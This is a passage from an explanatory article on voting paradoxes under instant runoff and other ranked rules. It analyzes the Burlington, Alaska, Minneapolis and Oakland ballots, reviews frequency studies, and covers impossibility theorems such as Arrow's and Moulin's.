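The fault therefore comes from eliminating candidates one after another by their points, no matter how many points a second place is worth. The two-round runoff has the same fault, since with three candidates it eliminates the same one as instant runoff. Fox and Bruyns list several rules that avoid monotonicity failures altogether, including plurality, the Borda count and Tideman's rule based on the largest head-to-head margins.

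### How close Burlington and Alaska came

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland*, place Burlington's 2009 mayoral race and Alaska's August 2022 special election among the ranked elections on record with the most paradoxes. Both places published the ballots, so we can calculate how many voters would have had to act differently.

In Alaska, Peltola won because Begich was eliminated before Palin. On Fox and Bruyns's version of the ballots, Palin led Begich by 5,176 first choices, so she would have been eliminated first if she had lost 5,177 of them, less than 3 percent of the votes cast. Graham-Squire and McCune's earlier study, which has slightly different totals, puts the number at 5,165.

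Fox and Bruyns imagine that 6,000 people who marked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,989 to 85,434. Gaining anywhere from 5,177 to 8,554 votes in this way would have made Peltola lose.

The outcome depends on which Palin voters switch to Peltola. If all of them had ranked Begich second, Begich would have lost one vote in the final for each vote Peltola gained, and Peltola would still have won. The failure requires many Palin voters whose ballots would never have transferred to Begich. In Alaska, 21,177 voters ranked only Palin.

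The Alaska election also shows the no-show paradox. If 5,177 of the 34,155 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,812 to 79,434. By voting, they helped to elect Peltola, whom they ranked below Begich.

Burlington would have required a larger shift in votes. Wright led Montroll by 740 votes when Montroll was eliminated, so at least 741 ballots, or about 8 percent of the total, would have had to change. If 741 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss, the actual winner, to the top of their ballots, Wright would have been eliminated, leaving Kiss to face Montroll, who had beaten him head to head by 588 votes.

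That lead is smaller than 741, so the result again depends on which voters switched. If all of them had ranked neither Kiss nor Montroll, Kiss would have gained 741 votes in the final and still won. But 495 of Wright's supporters already preferred Kiss to Montroll, so their votes would have gone to Kiss in that final anyway. If those 495 had switched, along with 246 who ranked neither man, Montroll would have won by 4,064 to 3,722. For Montroll to win, at least 154 of the 741 had to come from the 495.

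Staying at home would not have worked in the same way. Some 1,510 of Wright's supporters preferred Montroll to Kiss. If 741 of them had not voted, Montroll would have reached the final but lost to Kiss by 3,476 to 3,323. At least 741 of them had to stay at home for him to reach the final, but if more than 587 did, he could not win it. If 741 Wright supporters who ranked neither Montroll nor Kiss had stayed at home, Montroll would have won, but those voters had expressed no preference for him over Kiss. Burlington's ballots therefore contain a monotonicity failure but not a no-show paradox.

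### Does it matter if nobody could plan it?

In defense of instant runoff, FairVote's *Flaws with Voting Systems* argues that anyone can invent an example that makes a voting system look bad, so we should ask how realistic the example is and whether similar cases occur in real elections. In their study of American elections, Graham-Squire and McCune found it hard to believe that voters would misstate their preferences to bring about a monotonicity failure or a no-show paradox.

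This is surely right as a point about strategy. To exploit the no-show paradox in Alaska, Palin's supporters would have had to know that Begich would trail her by 5,176 votes, and then persuade between 5,177 and 8,554 people to stay at home. With that knowledge, they would have had no reason to stay at home, because there was a much easier way to elect Begich. Just 2,589 of those who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have swapped the two.

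Fox and Bruyns replied in 2025 that strategy is irrelevant, because debates, endorsements, advertisements and scandals change voters' minds during every campaign, and such changes could trigger a failure without anyone intending it. Peltola might have persuaded those 6,000 people in the last days of the campaign and lost the election as a result. She won, so that did not happen, but the reverse could have. Perhaps 6,000 people intended to rank Peltola first and Palin second, then dropped Peltola in the final week and voted only for Palin. The ballots would look exactly as they do now, and Peltola would have won because she lost their support. Nobody can tell whether this occurred, and Fox and Bruyns consider that uncertainty a clear weakness of the rule.

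Their reply refutes the objection about planning, but it doesn't show that the accident is likely. The shift has to be the right size and go from Palin to Peltola, largely bypassing Begich. A late scandal about Palin would more likely have sent her voters to Begich, the other Republican, and a shift half as large in that direction would have elected him without any paradox. The claim that Peltola may have won by losing votes also can't be tested, because nobody recorded those voters' rankings a week earlier.

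With three candidates, a winner who loses by moving up on some ballots can lose only to the candidate who was originally eliminated first. Moving up cannot put the original winner in last place, so they still reach the final, where they would still beat their original opponent. If the candidate who was originally eliminated now beats the original winner head to head, even though some voters have moved the original winner up, that candidate must have led by at least as much on the original ballots.

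The no-show paradox works in the same way. The absent voters all prefer the new winner to the old one, so counting them would increase the new winner's lead over the old. Either failure is possible in a three-candidate race only if a majority of voters with a preference between the first candidate eliminated and the winner already ranked the eliminated candidate higher. In Alaska that candidate was Begich, and in Burlington, once the count was down to three candidates, it was Montroll.

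These hypothetical failures are thus signs that instant runoff overrode a majority, which the ballots as cast already show. Critics therefore don't need to show that anyone's vote backfired by accident, and monotonicity failures add less to the case against instant runoff than their strangeness suggests. Someone who thinks it was right to eliminate Montroll and Begich for having too few first choices will probably not change their mind on learning that a few thousand different ballots would have saved one of them.

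The no-show paradox occurs when voters get a worse result by voting than they would have by staying home. In Alaska, those who ranked Palin first and Begich second did what voter guides recommend, yet they would have got a better result if a few thousand of them had not voted. Officials can truthfully tell voters that ranking a second choice will never hurt their first, but they cannot promise that voting will never backfire. Changing to a Condorcet-consistent rule would not entirely solve this, since Hervé Moulin proved that every such rule has no-show paradoxes once there are at least four candidates and enough voters.

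## How often do the paradoxes occur?

The elections in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022 are famous because they produced paradoxes, so they cannot show how often paradoxes occur. To estimate the frequency, researchers calculate probabilities from simple assumptions about voters, simulate electorates whose members have political positions, or search the ballots of real elections. Their estimates for a single paradox can range from about 1 percent to 100 percent, mostly because they count different things.

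### Ballots drawn at random

The oldest assumption, which theorists call impartial culture, is that each voter is equally likely to pick any ranking, independently of everyone else. Three voters ranking three candidates can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of those, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a cycle among three candidates rises toward 8.8 percent.

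That limit can be calculated from A's contests against B and C. A voter who ranks A first supports A in both contests, a voter who ranks A last supports A in neither, and a voter who ranks A second supports A in only one. Each case has a probability of one third, so A's two margins have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a very large electorate the margins follow a normal distribution, and the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + (1/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 30.4 percent. Only one candidate can beat both of the others, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is the sum of the probabilities for A, B and C. This is 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 91.2 percent, which leaves 8.8 percent for a cycle.

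Another common assumption, impartial anonymous culture, makes every division of the electorate among the six rankings equally likely. A division that gives one ranking 90 percent of the voters is as likely as an even split, so landslides become much more common. McCune and Wilson give the probability of no Condorcet winner as 6.25 percent.

Neither assumption describes real voters. Under impartial culture, every large election is nearly a tie. With 10,000 voters, the margin between two candidates is typically around 100 votes, and nobody comes close to a majority of first choices. Impartial anonymous culture allows clear winners, but rankings still don't depend on what the candidates stand for. In Alaska, 34,078 of Palin's supporters ranked her fellow Republican, Begich, second, and only 3,659 ranked Peltola second. Under both models, the reverse would be just as likely. Real voters mostly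 agree about which candidates resemble each other, and this agreement makes cycles less likely.

McCune and Wilson treat the two models as worst-case estimates. This is a good rule of thumb but not a guarantee, since an electorate divided equally among Condorcet's three rankings would always produce a cycle. Even random ballots seldom produce the most extreme paradoxes. In *Paradoxes of Voting*, Fishburn (1974) used computer-generated profiles to study five of them, including one in which a series of majority votes ends with an option that every voter likes less than some other option. He concluded that the extreme forms were exceedingly unlikely in practice.

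### Voters with positions

A spatial model gives every voter and candidate a position and assumes that voters prefer closer candidates. Black's theorem rules out cycles when all the positions lie on a single line, but in two dimensions they are possible, though rare. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman tested 12 models against real ranked ballots and found that a spatial model fitted best. In that model, the probability of a cycle among three candidates was 5 percent with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000.

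The probability of a cycle shrinks as the number of voters grows. If voters' positions are spread symmetrically in all directions around a center, the candidate nearest that center beats every rival. A cycle can then occur only when a small group of voters happens to be spread unevenly, and larger groups are more even.

Monotonicity failures do not disappear in the same way, because they depend on who is eliminated first. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) collects the published estimates. Joseph Ornstein and Robert Norman used a spatial model and found failures in 51 percent of elections in which three candidates were virtually tied. Nicholas Miller found a rate of about 10 percent when all three candidates had more than a quarter of the first choices. He also estimated a rate of 1.4 percent overall, and 33 percent in extremely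 close contests, from the results of English general elections between 1992 and 2010, which don't record second choices.

Closeness matters so much because moving the winner up on some ballots can make the winner lose only if the third candidate is strong. Suppose every voter ranks all three candidates, C goes out first, and A wins. If A is moved up, A can lose only if B goes out instead and C then beats A with more than half of the votes. C's votes in that final are C's first choices plus, at most, all of B's remaining ones, and B has fewer of those than C. So C must have started with more than a quarter of the first choices.

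Estimates of how often the no-show paradox occurs differ about tenfold depending on the model. McCune and Graham-Squire report 4.1 to 5.6 percent under the two random-ballot assumptions and 0.38 to 0.47 percent under a spatial model.

### Searching real ballots

Adam Graham-Squire and N. Zayatz were among the first to search a large set of cast vote records for monotonicity failures. They examined elections in San Francisco and Alameda County, California, between 2008 and 2016, and Burlington's 2009 mayoral race. They found one monotonicity failure and no instances of the no-show paradox. McCune and Graham-Squire express that one failure as three different rates.

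| Elections counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 | 1 | 0.7% |
| The 37 that went past the first round | 1 | 2.7% |
| The 13 competitive races with three candidates | 1 | 7.7% |

Graham-Squire and McCune give the middle number as 35. Each of the three rates correctly measures something different. But the one failure was Burlington, already well known as a problem election when the researchers added it to a Californian sample. They found no failures in California alone.

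Graham-Squire and McCune's later database covers 182 American elections from 2004 to 2022. It excludes elections in which a candidate won a majority of first choices, because these problems cannot arise in them.

| What they found | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner lost | 2 of 181 | 1.1% |
| No Condorcet winner | 1 of 182 | 0.5% |
| Spoiler | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Winner could lose by moving up | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
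| Loser could win by moving down | 2 of 182 | 1.1% |
| No-show paradox | 1 of 182 | 0.5% |

The two Condorcet winners who lost were Montroll and Begich. An earlier study by McCune and Wilson, which used many of the same elections, found two spoiler cases in 170. Graham-Squire and McCune say at least 100 other American elections had a majority winner, and adding those would lower every rate in the table.

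Some of these counts are minimums. Checking for a Condorcet winner is simple arithmetic, but to find a monotonicity failure, a program has to try changes to the ballots, and it may miss one that produces a failure. Spoilers are also hard to rule out when many candidates run. Minneapolis had 35 candidates for mayor in 2013, so there were billions of possible sets of losers to remove, and the researchers tested only some.

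Some of the failures that the program did find depend on an almost exact number of voters changing their ballots. In a 2020 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the last three candidates were Engardio with 14,119 votes, Melgar with 11,652 and Nguyen with 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio. If 800 people who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had swapped the two, Melgar would have been eliminated instead, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363, so losing support would have made Engardio the winner. This works only if between 798 and 802 voters swap. With fewer, Melgar survives, and with more, Engardio no longer beats Nguyen.

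With so few cases, the rates are also uncertain. If the 181 elections were a random sample, two lost Condorcet winners would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 4 percent. When the researchers added just one election, an Oakland race from November 2022, the number of upward failures rose from three to four and the number of downward failures from two to three.

The two losses by Condorcet winners, a rate of 1 percent, should be weighed against how seldom instant runoff changes the result at all. In 304 American elections, McCune and Wilson found only 18 in which the winner was not the candidate who led when three remained. Most voting rules usually choose the same winner. Fox and Bruyns cite a comparison of several rules on American ballots in which even the two that disagreed most, plurality and a version of the Borda count, chose the same winner about 76 percent of the time.

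### Larger collections

The newest collections of ballots are larger and confirm that cycles are rare in public elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. Researchers have also begun to use Australian ballots. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) combines them with Scottish and American data to compare instant runoff with plurality and Condorcet methods.

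Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, of which only 73.62 percent had a Condorcet winner. Many such polls have few voters, and in a small group one or two people can reverse a majority. An even number of voters can also tie, leaving no Condorcet winner even without a cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17 percent of its polls with at least ten votes but in only 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. Cycles are therefore likely to be more common in committees than in city elections.

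Older surveys give a higher figure because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle than about one that doesn't. Adrian Van Deemen collected 37 studies covering 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4 percent. Given this bias, the closeness to the 8.8 percent expected under impartial culture is probably a coincidence.

Most of the Scottish data comes from elections that fill several seats at once using the single transferable vote. In this system, a candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat and passes on any surplus. McCune and Graham-Squire searched 1,079 Scottish elections, only 30 of which had a single winner, and found some kind of anomaly in 62.

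That is 5.7 percent, but the figure includes an anomaly that single-seat elections cannot have, in which a losing candidate would have won if there were fewer seats. In an example with 501 voters, B wins when one seat is filled, but A and D win when two are filled. With two seats the quota falls from 251 to 168, so A is elected after the first elimination, and the transfer of A's surplus puts D less than one vote ahead of B. Each type of anomaly occurred in roughly 1 to 4 percent of the elections. Of the 30 single-winner elections, one had both an upward monotonicity failure and a no-show paradox.

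### The cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland

*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune, 2021) describes the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) examines another from a year later, the race for District 4 school director in Oakland, California. The published ballots give these head-to-head results.

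| Election | Contest | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |
| Minneapolis | Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 |
| Minneapolis | Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Oakland | Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 |
| Oakland | Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 |
| Oakland | Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 |

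Both are cycles in the recorded preferences. In each, the winner under instant runoff depended on who came last when three candidates remained. In Minneapolis, Gordon had 79 fewer votes than Worlobah and was eliminated, so Worlobah won. In Oakland, Manigo had 8,190 first choices to Hutchinson's 8,227 and was eliminated by those 37 votes, so Hutchinson won.

But Oakland's officials first declared the wrong winner. Because of a faulty setting, the counting software ignored ballots whose first choice was blank or a write-in, instead of moving on to the next name. McCune counts 235 such ballots that also ranked one of the three candidates. Without them, Hutchinson appeared to be in last place by 41 votes, so he was eliminated, and Resnick beat Manigo. Resnick had already taken office when the county announced the mistake in late December. He resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.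 Such a small error could change the winner because each of the three would lose head-to-head to one of the others.

Some voters did not rank all three candidates, and the cycles might not have survived if they had. Minneapolis lets people rank only three candidates, and five were running. McCune points out that the cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five. The limit could hide a voter's preference among the leading three only if the voter used two of the three places on the minor candidates, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin. There may not have been many such voters, but it would not take many to reverse Worlobah's 19-vote margin over Arab, which would have made Arab the Condorcet winner.

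Oakland's voters could rank all three candidates, but 3,740 people ranked only Resnick and so expressed no preference between Manigo and Hutchinson, who were 48 votes apart. If 51 percent of those voters preferred Hutchinson to Manigo, there was no cycle and the right candidate won by any majority standard.

One way to fill the gaps is to assume that people who ranked only one candidate would have divided in the same way as that candidate's other supporters. Both cycles remain under this assumption, with margins, in the order of the table, of about 175, 180 and 215 in Minneapolis and about 850, 115 and 100 in Oakland. So the cycles are not simply a product of short ballots, although nobody can be sure about contests this close.

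Both elections also have monotonicity failures in each direction. In Oakland, Resnick would have won if between 38 and 299 people who ranked him first and Manigo second had swapped the two. Hutchinson would then have been eliminated first, and Resnick would still have beaten Manigo. (McCune puts the upper limit at 598, but each swap takes a vote from Resnick and gives one to Manigo, so Resnick's lead of 599 would survive only 299 swaps.) In the other direction, Hutchinson would have lost if 2,000 people who ranked Resnick first and Hutchinson second had swapped the two. In Minneapolis, Arab would have won if between 80 and 112 people who ranked Arab first had ranked Gordon first instead. Much of the American record of monotonicity failures comes from these two elections.

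### Two paradoxes that are less rare

Extra ballots that rank a candidate last can make that candidate win, as could have happened in Minneapolis's Ward 8. McCune and Wilson call this the negative participation paradox and found it in 12 of 361 elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. In the same elections, researchers have found five upward monotonicity failures, three downward ones and two no-show paradoxes.

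It is more common because the third candidate can have almost no support, as long as we assume enough new voters. The paradox does require that the instant-runoff winner was not leading when three candidates remained, which was true of 26 of the 361 elections. Of those 26, 12 had the paradox, so when instant runoff overturns a plurality result, there is almost an even chance that enough extra votes for the weakest candidate could have restored it.

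The reinforcement paradox has by far the widest range of estimates. McCune and Wilson asked whether an election's ballots could be split into two groups so that a losing candidate would win both. Here are their results beside those for the other paradoxes.

| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture | Real elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 6.25% | 2 of 538 (0.4%) |
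| Negative participation | 15.8% | 7.3% | 12 of 361 (3.3%) |
| Reinforcement, any division | 100% | 24.9% | 103 of 416 (24.8%) |

The close match in the bottom row is a coincidence, because two differences offset each other. Under impartial anonymous culture, 44 percent of elections lack a majority winner, compared with 66 percent of the real ones. Among elections without a majority winner, the rate is 57 percent in the model and 38 percent in the real ballots. A model that places voters and candidates on a line gives an overall rate of about 17 percent.

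A quarter of all elections is a large share, but many of these divisions may matter no more than Roger Holland's did in Alaska's Senate District E. By any ordinary standard, nothing went wrong in Minneapolis's Ward 7 in 2023. The winner led on first choices and beat both rivals head to head, and the weakest candidate had under 4 percent of the vote. Yet the voters can be divided into two groups so that the runner-up wins both.

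McCune and Wilson therefore looked for divisions that followed real boundaries. They found the paradox in nine of 304 elections when they kept each precinct whole, and in one of 84 when they kept larger districts whole. In Oakland, one of the nine, Resnick would have won the two northernmost precincts and the other 14 if the two groups had been counted separately, yet he lost the whole district.

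The one case using larger districts is Alaska in August 2022, where the state's House districts can be divided into two groups that Begich wins. In one group, Peltola comes last by 16 votes. In the other, Palin comes last by 30, and Begich beats Peltola by 24. It took a computer search to find this division, and the two groups are not recognizable regions of the state. The rate that matters to voters is probably lower than nine in 304, since some of the precinct divisions were not neat geographical ones either.

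### Short ballots and absent candidates

These counts use only the preferences that voters wrote down. When McCune and Wilson filled in the short ballots in proportion to the complete ones, the number of negative participation paradoxes rose from 12 to 23. The number of elections in which the leader lost under instant runoff rose from 26 to 41, because more ballots could transfer.

The 2022 mayoral election in Corvallis, Oregon, shows how this happens. Maughan led on first choices and beat Struthers in the final round by 9,893 to 9,859, so no paradox was possible. But 847 voters had ranked only Hogg, who was eliminated first. Hogg's other supporters favored Struthers, and if those 847 had split the same way, Struthers would have won by 10,349 to 10,250, making the paradox possible.

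Missing preferences are common in American elections. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections that limited how many candidates people could rank, and in 38 of the 110 without such a limit. In one San Francisco district in 2010, the winner finished with 24.3 percent. People who leave candidates off may be indifferent between them, so filling in their ballots can create false paradoxes as well as reveal real ones. But a count from ballots with many blanks is not strong evidence that the voters' full preferences were free of paradoxes.

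Candidates who never run leave even less evidence. A moderate who expects to be squeezed out may decide not to stand, and the ballots will not show that this person would have beaten every rival head-to-head. Parties may also persuade a likely spoiler to withdraw, which prevents a failure that the data would have shown. The observed rate of Condorcet failures therefore understates both how much instant runoff disadvantages moderates and how often it would fail if anyone could run freely. None of these studies measures the size of either effect. A different voting rule would also attract different candidates, so old ballots cannot directly show its failure rate.

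Two elections with the same main candidates may differ, with several paradoxes in one and none in the other. In November 2022, three months after Alaska's special election, Peltola, Palin and Begich ran for the same seat again, along with a fourth candidate who got less than 2 percent of the vote. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. But Peltola had gained enough support, probably from higher turnout, to become the Condorcet winner, and Graham-Squire and McCune found none of the August failures in the November ballots.

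## Can any voting rule avoid all the paradoxes?

No voting rule avoids all the paradoxes in the previous sections, though almost every one has some rule that avoids it. Plurality is monotonic, the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, and instant runoff resists clones. But theorists have proved that some good properties are incompatible.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known of these proofs in 1950. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the whole group. The group's ranking may contain ties, but it must be as consistent as a voter's, and the rule must produce one from every possible profile. Arrow added these conditions:

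- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all of these conditions.

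Independence is the condition most rules break. In the 55-voter example, the Borda count puts D above E by 136 points to 134. If the nine DCEBA voters moved E above C, E would have 143 points and pass D, though nobody had changed their mind about D and E. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, unanimity and the ban on dictators, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

The usual proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for A over B if the result puts A above B whenever all the group's members do. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof shows that any group of two or more voters that is decisive for every pair contains a smaller group that is too, and repeating this step leaves a single voter.

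It begins by showing that a group with power over one pair of candidates has power over every pair. Suppose group G gets its way on A over B even when everyone else prefers B to A. Take a third candidate, C, and suppose G's members all rank A above C. By independence, we can move B on the ballots without changing how the result ranks A and C. Let G's members put B between A and C, and let everyone else put B above both. The result puts A above B because G gets its way, and B above C because every voter does. It must therefore put A above C, however the voters outside G rank those two. Similar moves extend G's power to every other pair.

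Now divide a decisive group into two parts and give the voters Condorcet's three rankings.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | ABC |
| The other part | BCA |
| Everyone else | CAB |

The whole group ranks B above C, so the result does too. If the result also ranks A above C, the ABC voters prevail over everyone else. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A and the BCA voters prevail over everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has power over one pair and therefore over all pairs. Repeating the division eventually leaves one voter, who is a dictator.

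The theorem shows that no rule that handles every profile can satisfy independence along with Arrow's other conditions. It does not show that no voting system is fair, as people sometimes think. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions.

Condorcet's ballots also show why no ranked rule that follows the majority in two-candidate races can eliminate spoilers. If the rule elects A on the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, then B's withdrawal would make C the winner by 2 to 1. The same happens, with different names, if it elects B or C.

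A related theorem concerns tactical voting. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured it in 1961, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance, and at least three candidates can win. Then either the rule has a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Anyone who objects to a particular rule because voters can manipulate it therefore has to show that manipulation is easier or more frequent than under another rule.

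### How to break a cycle

Condorcet-consistent rules need a way to choose a winner when the majorities cycle, for example if A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. A's worst defeat is by 30 votes, B's is by 10 and C's is by 20, so B wins.

Tideman's rule, ranked pairs, accepts the largest majorities first. It accepts C over A and then B over C, but rejects A over B because that would complete the cycle. The resulting order is B, C, A, so B wins again.

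Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a third way. Their rule discards the win with the smallest margin in each cycle, but only after checking every cycle. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated candidate is a winner. Here the rule discards A's win over B, which leaves B undefeated. At least one candidate is always undefeated, because if the defeats formed a cycle, the rule would have discarded the smallest of them.

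With three candidates and no equal margins, these rules always agree. In the 2021 Minneapolis cycle, they would all have discarded Worlobah's 19-vote win over Arab and elected Arab, while instant runoff elected Worlobah. In Oakland they would have elected Hutchinson, as instant runoff did.

With a fourth candidate, minimax and Split Cycle can elect different winners. Suppose D joins the cycle above and loses to A, B and C by 4 votes each. D's worst defeat is smaller than any other candidate's worst defeat, so minimax elects D, the Condorcet loser. Split Cycle still elects B, because D is not part of any cycle and so all three of its losses count as defeats. The example also shows that minimax fails the clones test. If every voter ranks D either first or last, then A, B and C are clones, and D wins only because there are three of them.

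Split Cycle sometimes leaves several candidates undefeated, even in large elections where no margins are equal. In simulations of very large electorates, Holliday and Pacuit found an average of 1.01 winners with four candidates and 1.16 with ten. When more than one candidate is undefeated, someone has to break the tie, by lot or with another election.

In return, Split Cycle prevents what its proponents consider the objectionable kind of spoiler. If A would win without B, and a majority prefers A to B, then A should still win when B runs and loses. Instant runoff violated this condition in Burlington and Alaska. Split Cycle can't violate it, because adding a candidate may create new cycles but never removes old ones, so it can cancel defeats among the other candidates but never add any. Minimax also satisfies the condition, but ranked pairs does not.

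The condition is weaker than Arrow's independence. In the cycle with margins of 10, 20 and 30, A would beat B if C withdrew, so A loses only because C is running. But C also beats A by 30 votes, the largest margin of the three. A has a much weaker complaint than Montroll or Begich, who beat the candidates who spoiled their elections head to head. Condorcet's ballots show that we can't prevent every spoiler, so it seems sensible to rule out only those whom the affected candidate beats.

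### Twelve voters are enough

Electing Condorcet winners makes some no-show paradoxes unavoidable. Moulin's original 1988 proof needed four candidates and 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced the number of voters to 12. This is the minimum for four candidates, because with up to 11 voters there is a Condorcet-consistent rule under which nobody ever gains by staying home.

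A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Twelve voters can rank four candidates in more than 36 quadrillion ways, too many to check, so the researchers first looked only at rules that depend on the head-to-head margins. When the solver reported a contradiction, they extracted a small set of conflicting conditions and turned it into a proof that covers all rules. For 11 voters, the solver found no contradiction and produced a working rule, a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 sets of margins. The rule picks a minimax winner in 99.8 percent of these sets.

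The proof for 12 voters is short enough to follow by hand. If no voter can get a better result by staying home, a winner must keep winning when voters who rank that candidate first join the election, and when voters who rank that candidate last leave it. The proof starts with ten voters, of whom three rank the candidates BDCA, three CABD, two ABDC and two DCAB. Swapping the names A and D, and also B and C, gives the same ballots, so we can assume the winner is A or B. Two ABCD voters now join. The winner must still be A or B, because otherwise the new voters would have gotten a better result by staying home.

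| Winner so far | Change | Winner must now be | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two BDCA voters leave and one ACDB voter joins | A | C |
| B | One DCAB voter and two CABD voters leave | B or D | None |
| B, after those three leave | Two BADC voters join | B | A |
| D, after those three leave | One ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join | D | B |

Every path ends with a Condorcet winner whom the rule can't elect without rewarding someone for staying home.

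Moulin found that minimax avoids the problem when there are only three candidates and ties are broken alphabetically. Holliday and Pacuit question how much his theorem matters, because it covers only rules that always name a single winner, and the usual Condorcet-consistent rules allow ties. But allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the problem becomes unavoidable. Brandt and colleagues found that this number is 17 if people judge a tie by the best candidate in it, and 14 if they judge it by the worst.

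Holliday and Pacuit have a better objection, that some no-show paradoxes are not faults. The margins below are modeled on one of their examples. Two voters who rank the candidates CBDA join the election.

| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | B by 5 | B by 7 |
| A against D | A by 5 | A by 3 |
| D against C | D by 7 | D by 5 |
| C against B | C by 3 | C by 5 |
| A against C | A by 1 | C by 1 |
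| B against D | D by 1 | B by 1 |

Minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle all elect B before the two new voters arrive and D afterwards, though both of them prefer B to D. Their ballots hurt B by strengthening C, who beats B, and help D by weakening A, who beats D. Swapping the names A and C, and B and D, turns the first column of margins into the second. So any rule that uses only the margins, treats the candidates alike and elects B before the two arrive must elect D afterwards.

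They propose two narrower tests. Extra voters who rank the winner first should not make that candidate lose, and extra voters who rank a loser last should not make that candidate win. Minimax and Split Cycle pass both, and ranked pairs fails both. Instant runoff passes the first but fails the second, as it did in Alaska, where people who ranked Peltola last helped elect her. That failure is harder to excuse than the one in the table, because those voters had given Peltola no support.

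### Condorcet winners and districts

Electing Condorcet winners also conflicts with reinforcement, the requirement that a candidate who wins every district win overall. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits the 1978 proof to Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick.

| District | Ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| East | 3 ABC, 2 BCA | A beats B and C, 3 to 2 each |
| West | 2 ACB, 2 CBA, 2 BAC | A perfectly balanced cycle |
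| Together | All 11 | B beats A, 6 to 5, and C, 7 to 4 |

The western ballots are symmetric among the three candidates, so a fair rule has to declare a three-way tie there. A wins the East outright, so A is the only candidate who wins in both regions. Reinforcement therefore requires A to win overall, but B is the Condorcet winner.

This supports Saari's view of cyclic ballots, because reinforcement requires that a balanced cycle never change the result of a larger election. The Borda count is consistent with his view and elects B both in the East and overall. But someone who thinks A should win the East, where A has three of the five first choices, must either give up reinforcement or deny victory to B, whom a majority of all 11 voters prefer to each rival.

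Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, partly avoids the conflict. For each possible order of the candidates, it counts the voters who agree with that order on each pair of candidates and adds up the counts. It then picks the order with the highest total. These totals add up across districts, so if two districts produce the same full order, the combined count produces it too. If the districts agree only on the winner, the combined count can still elect someone else.

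### Seven rules compared

The table below adds approval voting, in which each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. "Yes" means the rule always passes the test.

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Rejects the Condorcet loser | Monotonic | Free of no-show paradoxes | Free of reinforcement paradoxes | Independent of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
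| Plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, with care over ties |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approval voting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the voters |

Approval voting doesn't clearly pass or fail the test for clones, because a voter's ranking doesn't determine which candidates they approve. If a voter approves only one of two clones, only that one benefits.

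The Borda count, ranked pairs and Split Cycle each pass four of the six tests, so counting passes doesn't identify a best rule. The choice depends on whether electing Condorcet winners and resisting clones matters more than avoiding the no-show and reinforcement paradoxes.

### Felsenthal's verdict

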